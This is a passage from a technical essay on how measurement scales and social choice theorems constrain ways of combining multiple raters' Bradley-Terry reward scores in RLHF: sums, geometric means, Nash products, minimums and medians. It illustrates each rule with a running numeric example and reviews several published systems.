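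A leads by 0.2 whatever constant we add to each rater's scores. Doubling both raters' scores doubles the lead. To compare summed scores, we therefore need a fixed ratio between the two raters' units, but not a common zero point.

On independent interval scales, each rater's unit is free as well as her zero point. The free zero points already force a weighted sum, so let the weights be w₁ and w₂, both positive. If we multiply rater 1's scores by c, A's lead over B is

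1.7·w₂ − 1.5·c·w₁.

This is positive when c is small and negative when c is large. With equal weights, the winner changes when c passes 1.13. Other positive weights move this threshold but cannot remove it, so one of the weights has to be 0. With more raters, the same argument applies to any one of them against all the others, so only one rater can have a positive weight. Economists call this rater a dictator, because the combined ranking always follows hers. Without continuity, other raters may still decide between responses she scores equally.

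Independent ordinal scales allow all the changes that independent interval scales allow, and more, so no additional rule survives under them. Interval scales do no better, even though they contain more information. Kevin Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The extra information is about the relative sizes of the gaps between a rater's scores, and comparing two gaps takes at least three responses, so a rule that may use only the scores of A and B cannot use it. Rules that first standardise each rater's scores do use the other responses, so these theorems do not cover them.

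### Products and negative scores

If scores are positive and only their unit is arbitrary, taking logarithms turns the arbitrary unit into an arbitrary zero point. The combining rule must then be a weighted sum of the logarithms, which ranks responses in the same order as the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight.

Multiplying Bradley-Terry strengths, u = e^r, across raters is the same rule as adding the scores r, because the product of the strengths is e raised to the sum of the scores. For example, if two raters give response A strengths of 1.65 and 14.88, the product is 24.5, or e^3.2. If they give response B strengths of 7.39 and 2.72, the product is 20.1, or e^3.0. The geometric mean of the scores is a different rule because it multiplies the scores themselves, which is meaningful only if each rater's scale has a true zero.

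Weighted products survive rescaling only if scores cannot be negative. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that once negative scores are possible, one rater's score decides. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof. It starts by comparing responses with one that every rater scores 0. Suppose rater 1 gives a response 1,000 and rater 2 gives it −0.001. Changing each rater's unit can turn these scores into 0.001 and −1,000. The rule must rank the response the same way against the zero response in both versions, even though the first combines a large gain with a tiny loss and the second combines a tiny gain with a large loss. So when the raters' signs conflict, the sizes of the scores cannot matter. Nebel shows that a continuous and monotonic rule must then follow the sign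 of one particular rater, and that this rater also decides every other comparison.

### What a common scale allows

On a common ordinal scale, we can compare one rater's score with another's, but only to see which is higher. The sum fails here too, because it can reverse a ranking even when the order of the individual scores stays the same. If we lower 2.7 to 2.1 and keep 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the order of the four numbers doesn't change, but A's sum falls to 2.6, below B's 3.0.

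Almost the only combinations that survive rescaling are those that pick out one of the raters' scores. Suppose response A, with scores of 0.5 and 2.7, ties with a response that both raters score at 1.6, the mean of A's scores. We can stretch the common scale so that 1.6 becomes 2.0 while 0.5 and 2.7 stay in place. A must then also tie with a response that both raters score at 2.0. The response with two scores of 1.6 therefore ties with the response with two scores of 2.0, which violates monotonicity. The same contradiction arises for any number strictly between 0.5 and 2.7, so A's combined score must equal one of its two scores.

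Marichal and Mesiar find four possible combinations for two raters: rater 1's score, rater 2's score, the lower of the two, and the higher of the two. With three raters there are more, such as the higher of rater 1's score and the lower of the other two. If the rule must treat the raters alike, it can only return the score at a fixed rank, which for three raters means the minimum, median or maximum. On independent ordinal scales, where each rater's scores can be rescaled separately, even these don't survive rescaling, because we can move all of one rater's scores above or below another's.

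More rules survive rescaling when the raters share a common interval scale. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe the continuous and monotonic rules for two people. If such a rule also treats the raters alike, it gives a fixed weight q to the lower score and 1 − q to the higher one. A weight of 1 gives the minimum, 0.5 gives the mean, and 0 gives the maximum. The combined scores are 2.7 − 2.2q for A and 2.0 − q for B, so A scores higher if q is less than about 0.58. The scale doesn't determine q, so whoever chooses it must decide how much priority to give the less satisfied rater.

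Even this scale restricts how a rule can respond to inequality. Kevin Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks scores of 8 and 14 equal to scores of 10 and 10. The rule must then also rank 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, equal to 10 and 10, because halving or doubling the distances from 10 gives those pairs. A rule on a common interval scale can therefore penalise inequality, but it cannot penalise large inequalities proportionally more than small ones.

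With three or more raters, we might also require that a rater who scores two responses equally doesn't affect which one wins. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that, under a few mild conditions, this leaves weighted sums and two other rules, leximin and leximax. Leximin compares the responses' lowest scores first, then their second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. Leximax does the same but starts from the highest scores. If we also require continuity, only weighted sums remain.

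### The same theorems in economics

Measurement theorists and economists arrived at these results with different questions. R. Duncan Luce, whose choice rule underlies the Bradley-Terry model, proposed in 1959 that an admissible change to the inputs of a formula must lead to an admissible change in its output. Marichal explains how this principle becomes an equation. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output F are ratio scales with separate units, then for all positive a₁ and a₂,

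F(a₁·x₁, a₂·x₂) = R(a₁, a₂) · F(x₁, x₂),

where R is positive and depends only on the changes of unit. János Aczél and colleagues solved this equation and found that, with continuity, only products of powers satisfy it. Aczél and Fred Roberts, the measurement theorist, later raised the corresponding question for independent ordinal scales, and Kim proved that a continuous rule must depend on a single input.

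In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to turn individuals' rankings of policies into one ranking for society. He proved that if the method must work for all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two policies only by how people rank those two, then one person's ranking always prevails. Amartya Sen extended the question in 1970 by replacing rankings with utilities, numbers that represent how well off each person is. Economists could then ask which comparisons of utility between people are enough to avoid Arrow's result.

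According to Kevin Roberts, Sen proved that measuring each person's utility on a separate interval scale does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if gains and losses can be compared across people but levels of utility cannot, weighted sums are the only possible rules. Roberts proved in 1980 that if only levels can be compared, every possible rule selects one person's utility, either by who the person is or by position, such as the worst off. These rules are the functions of minima and maxima in Marichal and Mesiar's survey. Weymark and Tsui's 1997 theorem covers the case where each person's utility is measured on a separate ratio scale.

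The results agree because both fields impose the same mathematical requirement. An economist who says that utilities are not comparable between people allows each person's numbers to be transformed separately, which is what a measurement theorist means by independent scales. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, report that the economists built this approach on measurement theory, including the work of Stevens and Luce. The agreement is therefore good evidence for the mathematics but not independent evidence that the requirement is right.

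Economists normally assume that higher utilities count in a policy's favour. Some of Marichal and Mesiar's results do not assume this, so they also permit a rule that ranks responses in the opposite order to rater 1's. Likewise, Aczél's products may have negative exponents, which would make the combined score fall when a rater's score rises. Requiring monotonicity excludes both the reversed ranking and the negative exponents.

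### Should a rule depend on the unit?

Morreau and Weymark object that a rule using only numbers cannot distinguish a change of unit from a real change in people's lives, a problem Sen had pointed out in 1977. In their example, two people have well-being of 40 and 70 under one policy, and 50 and 50 under another. We might prefer the first policy for its higher total. If everyone's well-being halves, the numbers become 20 and 35 under the first policy and 25 and 25 under the second, and we might now prefer the second because it gives priority to the worse-off person. But if we also halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to their original values. A rule that uses only the numbers must then select the first policy again, even though people are worse off than before. Morreau and Weymark therefore let the rule depend on the scales as well as the numbers.

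For raters, this suggests a way to keep a weighted sum when units change. If we double rater 1's scores, we halve her weight. A's combined score is then 0.5 · 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.2 and B's is 0.5 · 4.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, as before. We can therefore weigh raters against each other despite the theorem for interval scales, which shows that weights have no fixed effect until someone states the units they apply to. Someone also has to decide how much one unit of rater 1's score should count relative to one unit of rater 2's, and the raters' choices do not determine this.

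### What adding Bradley-Terry scores assumes

Bradley-Terry scores appear to avoid the problem, because the noise fixes each rater's unit and leaves only the zero point free. The theorem for difference scales then permits the sum. However, a rater's score gap is her sensitivity, β, multiplied by the gap in how much she values the two responses, v. Apart from constants, the sum of two raters' scores is therefore

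β₁·v₁ + β₂·v₂.

Adding the scores weights each rater by her sensitivity, so a rater who chooses more consistently counts for more. This assumes that equal consistency of choice means equal strength of preference.

Suppose rater 1 starts reading the responses more carefully and her sensitivity doubles. She now chooses B over A 95% of the time instead of 82%, and her scores double. The combined scores become 3.7 for A and 5.0 for B, so B wins, although neither rater has changed her opinion of either response.

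The best argument for this assumption is that people make more mistakes when they see little difference between two options, so a rater who hardly cares about the choice will often choose inconsistently and get small score gaps. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) revive the idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. They argue that real choices reflect the limited accuracy of human perception, and that just noticeable differences make comparisons of utility differences meaningful, which they are not in the textbook theory of utility.

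If we define a just noticeable difference as a gap that a rater judges correctly 75% of the time, it equals log 3, or about 1.10 points of Bradley-Terry score, for every rater. Rater 1's preference for B is then 1.37 noticeable steps and rater 2's preference for A is 1.55, so A has the higher total. On this view, the noise unit is a natural unit for comparing people, and summing scores amounts to adding up noticeable steps.

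Another argument applies when the raters are judging a matter of fact, such as which of two summaries contains fewer errors. Suppose that rater 1 is right 82% of the time and rater 2 is right 85% of the time, that they make mistakes independently, and that A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. If rater 1 votes for B and rater 2 votes for A, the odds that A is better are

(0.18 / 0.82) · (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.2.

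That is e^0.2, up to rounding, and 0.2 is A's lead in the sum. Adding log-odds is therefore the right way to combine the two votes, and the more reliable rater should count for more. But this holds only if a rater's consistency equals her accuracy, and a rater who always prefers the longer summary is perfectly consistent but may often be wrong.

Summing scores is harder to justify when raters differ in taste, because there is no shared right answer that more consistent raters are more likely to pick. A rater may choose inconsistently because she is tired, rushed or less fluent in the language, even if she cares a great deal about the result. Summing then gives her less influence for reasons unrelated to her preferences.

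Counting noticeable steps also favours people who perceive finer distinctions. Someone who can distinguish ten levels of politeness has more steps between the rudest and politest responses than someone who can distinguish only three, but does not necessarily care more about politeness. The premise that one noticeable step matters equally to everyone is a moral judgement, which more accurate measurement of the steps cannot confirm.

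The assumption is least plausible for raters who make no mistakes. If rater 1 always picks the response she prefers, her scores have no finite best fit. The developers' training settings then determine how large the gaps between her scores become, and larger gaps give her more influence on the sum. Raters who know how the system works could also gain influence by following a rigid rule, because consistent choices produce large gaps.

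Kevin Roberts argues that if strength of preference does have a common scale, there are ways to estimate the missing information. One way would be to ask a panel how the raters' units compare, but its members may disagree. His earlier paper, *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1996), studied how to merge such conflicting comparisons and found similar restrictions. The merged comparison must take the form of a product if the panel's comparisons include ratios of utility, and must follow one member's comparisons if they cover only levels and differences.

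A developer often doesn't need an exact exchange rate. Let c be the value of one unit of rater 1's score in units of rater 2's. Both raters score A and B above C and D, so four of the six comparisons between responses have the same result for every positive c. In the other two, A beats B if c is below 1.13, and C beats D if c is below 1.67. If the developer is confident that neither unit is worth more than 1.5 times the other, then C beats D, but the choice between A and B still depends on c.

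## Geometric means of raters' scores

Developers who want a compromise between two raters sometimes take the geometric mean of their scores, the square root of the product, instead of the sum. The arbitrary constant in a rater's scores cancels when we compare the sums for two responses, but not when we compare the products. For this reason, researchers sometimes replace the scores in the product with one of three quantities calculated from them. The table shows, for each product, whether changing only one rater's scale can reverse the order of two responses.

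| What we multiply | Adding a constant to one rater's scores | Changing one rater's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Can reverse the order | Keeps the order |
| Exponentials of scores | Keeps the order | Can reverse the order |
| Gains over a reference response | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Probabilities of beating a reference response | Keeps the order | Can reverse the order |

Taking the square root never changes which of two positive products is larger, so the products alone are enough to find the winner.

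### Multiplying the scores

On the original scores, B has the higher geometric mean, 1.41 to 1.16. If we add 2 to all of rater 1's scores, A's scores become 2.5 and 2.7 and B's become 4.0 and 1.0, so A has the higher geometric mean, 2.60 to 2.00. Adding 0.4 is enough to put A ahead. Rater 1's choices do not determine this constant, so they do not determine which response has the higher geometric mean.

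Changing the unit of one rater's scores doesn't change which option has the higher geometric mean. Doubling rater 1's scores, for example, doubles both products, so B still wins. Balance, which people often say the geometric mean favours, does depend on the units. If we divided rater 1's scores by 10, A would have 0.05 and 2.7 and B would have 0.2 and 1.0. B would still win, although neither pair looks balanced.

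Zeros and negative scores also cause problems. C and D tie at 0 because each has one score of 0, although zero has no special meaning on either rater's scale. If we subtract 1 from rater 1's scores, A's product becomes −1.35, which has no real square root. Ranking by the product without taking the root does not help, because two scores of −3 give a product of 9, while two scores of 2 give only 4.

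A developer could add the same constant c to both raters' scores to keep everything positive. A's product minus B's is then

0.2·c − 0.65.

The 0.2 is A's lead in the sum, and the 0.65 is B's lead in the original product, so B wins if c is below 3.25 and A wins if it is above. As c grows, ranking by the product becomes closer to ranking by the sum, so a developer who adds a large constant for safety is doing nearly the same thing as adding the scores.

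### Multiplying exponentials and pooling policies

The exponential of a score is always positive, and multiplying the exponentials ranks responses exactly as adding the scores does. The geometric mean of the exponentials, e raised to the mean score, is 4.95 for A and 4.48 for B. As with the sum, A ranks higher whatever constant we add to each rater's scores, but B ranks higher if we double only rater 1's scores.

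We get the same rule if we combine trained policies instead of scores. Suppose we train one policy on each rater's scores, with the usual penalty at weight 1 and a starting policy that produces the four responses equally often. We then take the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each response and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on rater 1's scores | 14% | 65% | 9% | 12% |
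| Policy trained on rater 2's scores | 73% | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 42% | 38% | 11% | 10% |

Training a single policy on the mean of the two raters' scores gives exactly the last row. Each rater's policy is proportional to the starting policy times e^r, so taking the geometric mean of the policies averages the scores in the exponent. Statisticians call this logarithmic opinion pooling. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO does not multiply the starting policy by e^r, so under GRPO averaging the scores is not interchangeable with taking the geometric mean of the policies.

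Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, place the mean score in a larger family of rules:

combined score = (1/α) · log(average of e^(α·r) over raters).

The formula approaches the ordinary mean of the scores as α approaches 0, the lowest score as α goes to minus infinity, and the highest score as α goes to infinity. It is the logarithm of a power mean of the exponentials e^r. A power mean raises each number to a power, averages the results and then undoes the power.

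Park and colleagues require their rules to satisfy translation independence, which means that adding the same constant to every rater's scores must not change the ranking. This is not enough for separately trained reward models, because each has its own constant. With α = −1, B beats A by 1.4 to 1.1, but after we add 2 to rater 1's scores, A beats B by 2.6 to 1.6. The ranking is unaffected by separate constants only when α = 0. In their training method, Park and colleagues subtract the average combined score of a reference policy, but they do this after combining the raters' scores, so it cannot correct for differences between the raters' zero points.

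Park and colleagues also consider raters who state a probability for each response, and pool those probabilities with a formula that has the same α. At α = 0, the formula is the geometric pooling in the table. They note that geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that updating everyone's probabilities on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

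According to their Theorem 4.3, if raters choose by Luce's rule and share a lower bound on their rewards, pooling their probabilities is equivalent to combining their scores, for every α. At α = 0, this is true even without the shared bound. For other values of α, the shared bound seems too weak to guarantee it. Both raters in the example have a lowest score of 0, but at α = 1, A gets 44% if we pool the probabilities and 52% if we combine the scores first. The exponentials of rater 2's four scores add up to 20.2 and those of rater 1's to 11.4, so rater 2 counts for more when we combine the scores first. The two methods would agree if these totals were equal.

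### Multiplying gains over a reference response

If we subtract each rater's score for a reference response before multiplying, the arbitrary constant in her scores cancels. Changing her unit multiplies all her gains over the reference by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking either. The theorem that a ranking can depend on only one rater's scores when raters have independent interval scales doesn't apply here, because it covers only rules that use just the scores of the two responses being compared, and this rule also uses the scores of a third, the reference.

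The rule survives every change of scale, but its result depends on the reference.

| Reference | A's gains | A's product | B's gains | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 and 2.2 | 1.10 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.2 and 2.7 | 0.54 | 1.7 and 1.0 | 1.70 |

A wins if C is the reference, and B wins if D is. Both raters score C and D below A and B, so the system would never return either of them, yet the choice between them determines the winner. When D is the reference, rater 1's gain for A is only 0.2, which lowers A's product.

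The mathematician John Nash arrived at the product of gains in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. His reference is the outcome they get if they fail to agree. He imposed four requirements on the outcome they choose:

- No available outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- Changing either person's unit or zero point makes no difference.
- If the available gains look the same when we swap the two people, both gain equally.
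- Removing outcomes that they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

Only the outcome with the largest product of gains meets all four. The argument is easiest to follow if the system may choose at random between A and B, with C as the reference. The product of average gains is then largest when the system chooses A 52% of the time, which gives rater 1 an average gain of 1.22 and rater 2 an average gain of 1.38.

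1. Divide rater 1's gains by 1.22 and rater 2's by 1.38. The mixture now gives both raters a gain of 1. A gives them 0.41 and 1.59, and B gives them 1.64 and 0.36.
2. A's gains now add up to 2, and so do B's and those of every mixture of the two. Imagine a larger problem in which every pair of gains adding up to at most 2 is available. This problem treats the raters alike, so they must gain equally and waste nothing, which means a gain of 1 each.
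3. Remove the pairs that the original problem does not offer. The pair they chose is still there, so it remains the choice.
4. Restore the original units. The choice is still the mixture with 52% A.

The same steps work for any set of options that allows mixing. No available pair can lie beyond the line in step 2, because moving a little towards such a pair would raise the product, which is already at its maximum.

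With D as the reference, the best mixture contains only 27% A. The choice of reference therefore still matters when mixing is allowed, but it changes the proportions rather than reversing the outcome.

In a negotiation, the reference is what each side gets if talks fail. Raters of a chatbot are not negotiating, and their disagreement doesn't lead to any particular response, so the developer has to choose a reference response, perhaps a refusal or the current model's answer. That choice affects how much each rater's preferences count.

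In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the product to any number of people. They measure everyone's gains from an origin that is one of the worst states imaginable for everybody, so the gains are positive. Fixing this zero point turns each person's interval scale into a ratio scale, for which products are permissible. Because they treat people alike, every gain has the same exponent.

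An origin of this kind works poorly with pairwise comparisons. The obvious candidate is a string of gibberish, which raters would reject almost every time. Suppose both raters' reward models score it at −10. A then wins by 133.35 to 132. If rater 2's model scores it at −20 instead, B wins by 252 to 238.35. In either case, all four responses would beat the gibberish at least 99.995% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the two scores with any realistic amount of data. A worse reference is less likely to produce negative gains, but its score is also harder to estimate.

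With a better reference, some responses will be worse than the reference for at least one rater. If C is the reference, D's gains are 0.3 and −0.5, and their product is negative. If B is the reference, D's gains are −1.7 and −1.0, and their product is 1.70, as though D were an improvement. Nash's setting excludes such outcomes because anyone who would do worse than the reference can refuse to agree. Applied to raters, this rule gives each one a veto. If A is both the model's current answer and the reference, B cannot replace it because rater 2 would lose, so rater 1 cannot get any improvement.

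Small gains also make the result sensitive to errors. With C as the reference, A's lead over B disappears if rater 2's score for B rises from 1.00 to 1.06, which corresponds to her choosing B over C 64% of the time instead of 62%. The same error would not eliminate A's lead of 0.2 in the sum.

### Multiplying probabilities of beating a reference

We can avoid negative numbers by converting each gain into the probability that the rater prefers the response to the reference. With C as the reference, these probabilities are 0.62 and 0.90 for A, and 0.88 and 0.62 for B. Their product is higher for A (0.560) than for B (0.548). With D as the reference, the product is higher for B (0.618) than for A (0.515).

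The products of probabilities agree with the Nash products here, but they depend on the unit. If we keep C as the reference and double rater 2's scores, B has the higher product of probabilities, 0.644 to 0.615, whereas A still has the higher product of gains. In noise units, however, each probability is observable, so we could estimate all four without fitting a reward model by asking the raters to compare A with C and B with C many times.

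Wang and colleagues use this product to combine criteria. They add their transformed scores, log σ(r − reference score), the logarithms of these probabilities. The trained policy should then respond as the starting policy would if we kept only its responses that beat the reference on every criterion.

This interpretation requires the judgements on different criteria to be independent given the prompt and the response. Helpful responses may still tend to be more or less harmful than others. But if a response has a 90% chance of passing on helpfulness, that chance must be the same whether or not it passes on harmlessness. Separate reward models cannot confirm this, because each describes only one criterion. In the example with C as the reference, without independence, the chance that both raters approve could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.62 for A and from 0.50 to 0.62 for B, so either response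 could be ahead. Independence is plausible for two raters working alone, but less so for one person judging two criteria, who may mark an annoying answer down on both.

Wang and colleagues use two responses to show how this differs from adding raw scores. One beats the reference 90% of the time on both criteria. The other beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second.

| | Raw scores relative to the reference | Sum | Product of probabilities |
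|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 2.20 and 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| 45% and 99% | −0.20 and 4.60 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Training on raw sums with a penalty weight of 1 does not change the odds between the two responses. Training on transformed sums multiplies the odds of the first by about 1.8. Rising from 90% to 99% on one criterion adds 2.4 to the raw score, enough to offset a fall from 90% to 45% on the other, but it multiplies the probability by only 1.1.

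The team tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using public datasets with 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half to train the policy. Because harmlessness tends to crowd out helpfulness, the combined runs used only prompts from the helpfulness data. The researchers compared the transformed sum with weighted averages of the raw scores, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the ones that did best. A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both criteria.

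The transformed sum won more often at every level of divergence from the starting policy, and also in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 candidates. Wang and colleagues argue that best-of-n sampling stays too close to the starting policy to exploit the reward model's errors much, so they attribute the improvement there mainly to requiring both criteria to be satisfied. The advantage grew when training moved the policy far from its starting point, because the raw scores kept rewarding higher harmlessness. But a win required success on both criteria, which favours a method designed to achieve that. A judge who let great helpfulness compensate for mediocre harmlessness might have preferred the raw sum.

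The transformed sum has no explicit weights, so the references determine how much each criterion counts. If one criterion's reference is low, the probability of beating it soon approaches 1, and training concentrates on the other criterion. For best-of-n sampling, the team set both references at the starting policy's median score. For reinforcement learning, where the best raw average had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They estimated these percentiles by predicting the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and assuming a normal distribution.

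In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid function directly to raw scores gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed. This fits the theory, because applying the function directly makes zero the reference for every prompt, and zero has no consistent meaning from one prompt to the next.

The same formula would work for many raters, but unanimous approval becomes an extreme aim. If each of 100 raters independently has a 90% chance of approving a response, the chance that all of them approve is about 0.003%. Ranking responses by this chance still makes sense, but few developers would say that unanimous approval is their goal.

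### Zero points in published systems

The product of scores is safest when zero means that a person gets nothing. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that serve several users at once, such as a delivery company's planning system. Maximising the sum of the users' rewards can leave some of them with nothing. With two users, rewards of 10 and 0 have a larger sum than rewards of 4 and 4, but a smaller geometric mean.

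Fan and colleagues point out that the geometric mean is scale invariant and conclude that engineers do not need to tune the relative scales of the rewards. This is correct for deliveries, because zero deliveries is a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary. Applying the conclusion to scores learned from pairwise comparisons would be a mistake, because their zero point is arbitrary too.

They also have to decide whether to average over runs before or after taking the geometric mean. Suppose one policy gives a reward of 1 to one of two users, chosen at random in each run, and nothing to the other, while a second policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. If we average each user's rewards first, the random policy has the higher geometric mean, 0.5. If we take the geometric mean of each run first, the random policy scores 0 every time. Fan and colleagues choose the second method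 to require fairness within each run, although they prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy is then computationally intractable in general.

For reward models, all of a rater's prompt-specific constants can affect the result if we multiply the raters' scores on each prompt before averaging over prompts. If we average each rater's scores over all prompts first, only the average of her constants can affect it.

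*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a default policy as the zero point. It studies a maternal health programme in India whose staff can telephone only some of the women enrolled. The experiments allowed 210 calls per round for 2,100 beneficiaries. A health worker asks the system to prioritise certain groups, such as older women and women with low incomes. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code, and a simulator estimates how well each candidate serves each group. The system then selects one candidate using a power mean of these estimates, and users can choose the sum, the geometric mean or the minimum.

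The simulator scores each group by the group's relative improvement over its result under the default policy. A score of 0.1 means the group does 10% better, so the unit for each group is its result under the default. The choice of units affects how the sum and the minimum rank candidates, but not how the geometric mean ranks them. The geometric mean becomes a Nash product with the default policy as the reference. Verma and colleagues define their power means only for positive scores, but a group's score is negative when it does worse than under the default. If two groups both do 10% worse, the product of their scores is 0.01, the same as if both did 10% better.

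As a quicker alternative to the simulator, they ask a language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. The geometric mean then treats a rating of 4 as twice a rating of 2. A candidate rated 1 and 5 beats a candidate rated 2 and 2, because the products of their ratings are 5 and 4. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 and 1, and the second candidate would win.

Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that moderate errors in the scores can cause. If every estimated score is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times the true score, the selected candidate's power mean is at most 19% below the best available. The bound requires a scale with a true zero, because moving the zero changes the size of a proportional error. In the experiments, selecting by the geometric mean did slightly worse than selecting by the sum on all the relevant measures, but both did better than letting a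 language model choose.

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn scores from pairwise comparisons by fitting a Bradley-Terry model for each party, which can be a person or a group. They choose the policy with the highest geometric mean of the parties' average scores. To keep these averages positive, they add to every score a constant C₀ that is larger than the largest absolute score the model allows. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels out of every comparison and that different values of it may lead to different policies.

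In the running example, no score exceeds 2.7, so 3 and 4 are both large enough values of C₀. B has the higher product when C₀ is 3 (20.00 to 19.95), but A does when C₀ is 4 (30.15 to 30.00). Zhong and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy for the chosen C₀ as the data grow, but more comparisons would not help anyone choose between 3 and 4.

Using the same C₀ for everyone does not give the parties a common zero point either. Each party's score is a weighted sum of features that a neural network computes from the text. Adding a fixed amount to every feature leaves all comparisons unchanged but shifts each party's scores by an amount that depends on its weights. The origin of the feature space, which no rater chose, therefore sets a separate zero point for each party.

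This can undo the compromise the geometric mean is supposed to find. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one party scores three options 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The sums are equal, and the middle option has the highest product. It still has the highest product if we add the same constant to both parties' scores. But if we add 1 to only the first party's scores, the products become 0, 0.75 and 1, and the third option wins. Park and colleagues report that Zhong's team also considered subtracting each party's lowest score before multiplying. This removes the separate constants, but makes the result depend on which responses are available. In the running example, both raters' lowest score is 0, so B wins by 2.00 to 1.35. If we add a response that rater 1 scores at −1 and rater 2 at 0, A wins by 4.05 to 3.00, although nobody would choose the new response.

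Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built an earlier system that let its users choose between the mean, the product and the minimum, and they tested the difference on people. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they had small groups in the United Kingdom write down their opinions on political questions. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then used each participant's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and a power mean combined the predictions.

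Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants. Their data could have given this assumption some support, because everyone rated statements on the same seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But they turned the ratings into pairs and trained the reward model to predict which statement in each pair a participant preferred. Adding a constant to all the scores for one combination of question and opinion doesn't change these predictions, so each participant has her own zero point. Changing these constants can change how the product and the minimum rank the candidates, but not how the mean ranks them. The training also doesn't ensure that the scores are positive.

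In a separate experiment, participants rated statements that the system had selected by each of the three rules. When the three measures were calculated from these ratings, no rule did best on the measure it was meant to maximise. Statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum rating than statements selected by the minimum, the opposite of what was intended, and this was the only difference that was clearly more than chance. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean already raised the lowest ratings, so the three rules had similar effects.

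Arbitrary constants could also explain why the mean did better even on the minimum rating. They would add errors to selection by the product or the minimum but would not affect selection by the mean. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. To test whether the constants are responsible, researchers could subtract each participant's predicted score for a fixed reference statement before applying the three rules, and see whether the product and the minimum then do better on their own measures.

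## Minimums, medians and standardised averages

Developers who don't trust any single reward model often train several and combine the scores cautiously, for example by giving each response the lowest score it receives. In the running example, this rule ranks B above A, because B's lowest score is 1.0 and A's is 0.5. Adding 2 to all of rater 1's scores changes none of her predicted choices, but it raises A's lowest score to 2.5 and leaves B's at 1.0, so A now ranks above B. Changing her unit can also reverse the ranking. If we triple her original scores, A's lowest score is 1.5 and B's is still 1.0.

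Ranking responses by their minimum or median score across raters gives the same order if we apply the same order-preserving change to every rater's scores. Applying such a change to only one rater's scores can alter the order, so these cautious rules need all raters' scores to be on a common scale.

### The median and the mean minus the standard deviation

Two raters are too few to test the other cautious rules. With two scores, the median equals the mean, and the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, so the mean minus the standard deviation is the lower score. Suppose a third rater scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.6.

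| Rule | Original scores: A, B | Winner | After adding 2 to rater 1's scores: A, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.47, 1.53 | B | 2.13, 2.20 | B |
| Median | 1.2, 1.6 | B | 2.5, 1.6 | A |
| Minimum | 0.5, 1.0 | B | 1.2, 1.0 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.55, 1.12 | B | 1.47, 0.90 | A |

The arbitrary constants matter only when the gaps between responses differ across reward models, which is when a developer wants a cautious rule. If the gaps are the same in every model, the constants shift every response's combined score by the same amount under each rule.

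Large differences between the constants can let one model alone determine how responses are ranked. If we subtract 10 from rater 1's scores, hers is the lowest score for every response, so the minimum follows her ranking. With three models whose constants lie far apart, the median follows the ranking of the model with the middle constant. The mean minus the standard deviation becomes a weighted sum in which models with higher constants get lower weights. For five models with widely and evenly spaced constants, the weights are about 0.48, 0.34, 0.20, 0.06 and −0.08, so the combined score falls when the model with the highest constant gives a response a higher score.

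Even when the models share a common scale, subtracting the standard deviation can also lower a response's combined score when one model scores it higher, because disagreement in either direction raises the standard deviation. If five models all give a response a score of 1, its combined score is 1. If one of them gives it 2 instead, the mean rises to 1.2 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.4, so the combined score falls to 0.8.

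### Ensembles that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues write that if reward models have different values of the constant C(x), "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Their experiments are the main test of these rules on real preference data.

They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, again with different seeds. This let them build five-member ensembles of two kinds, one with members from different pretraining runs and one with members that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

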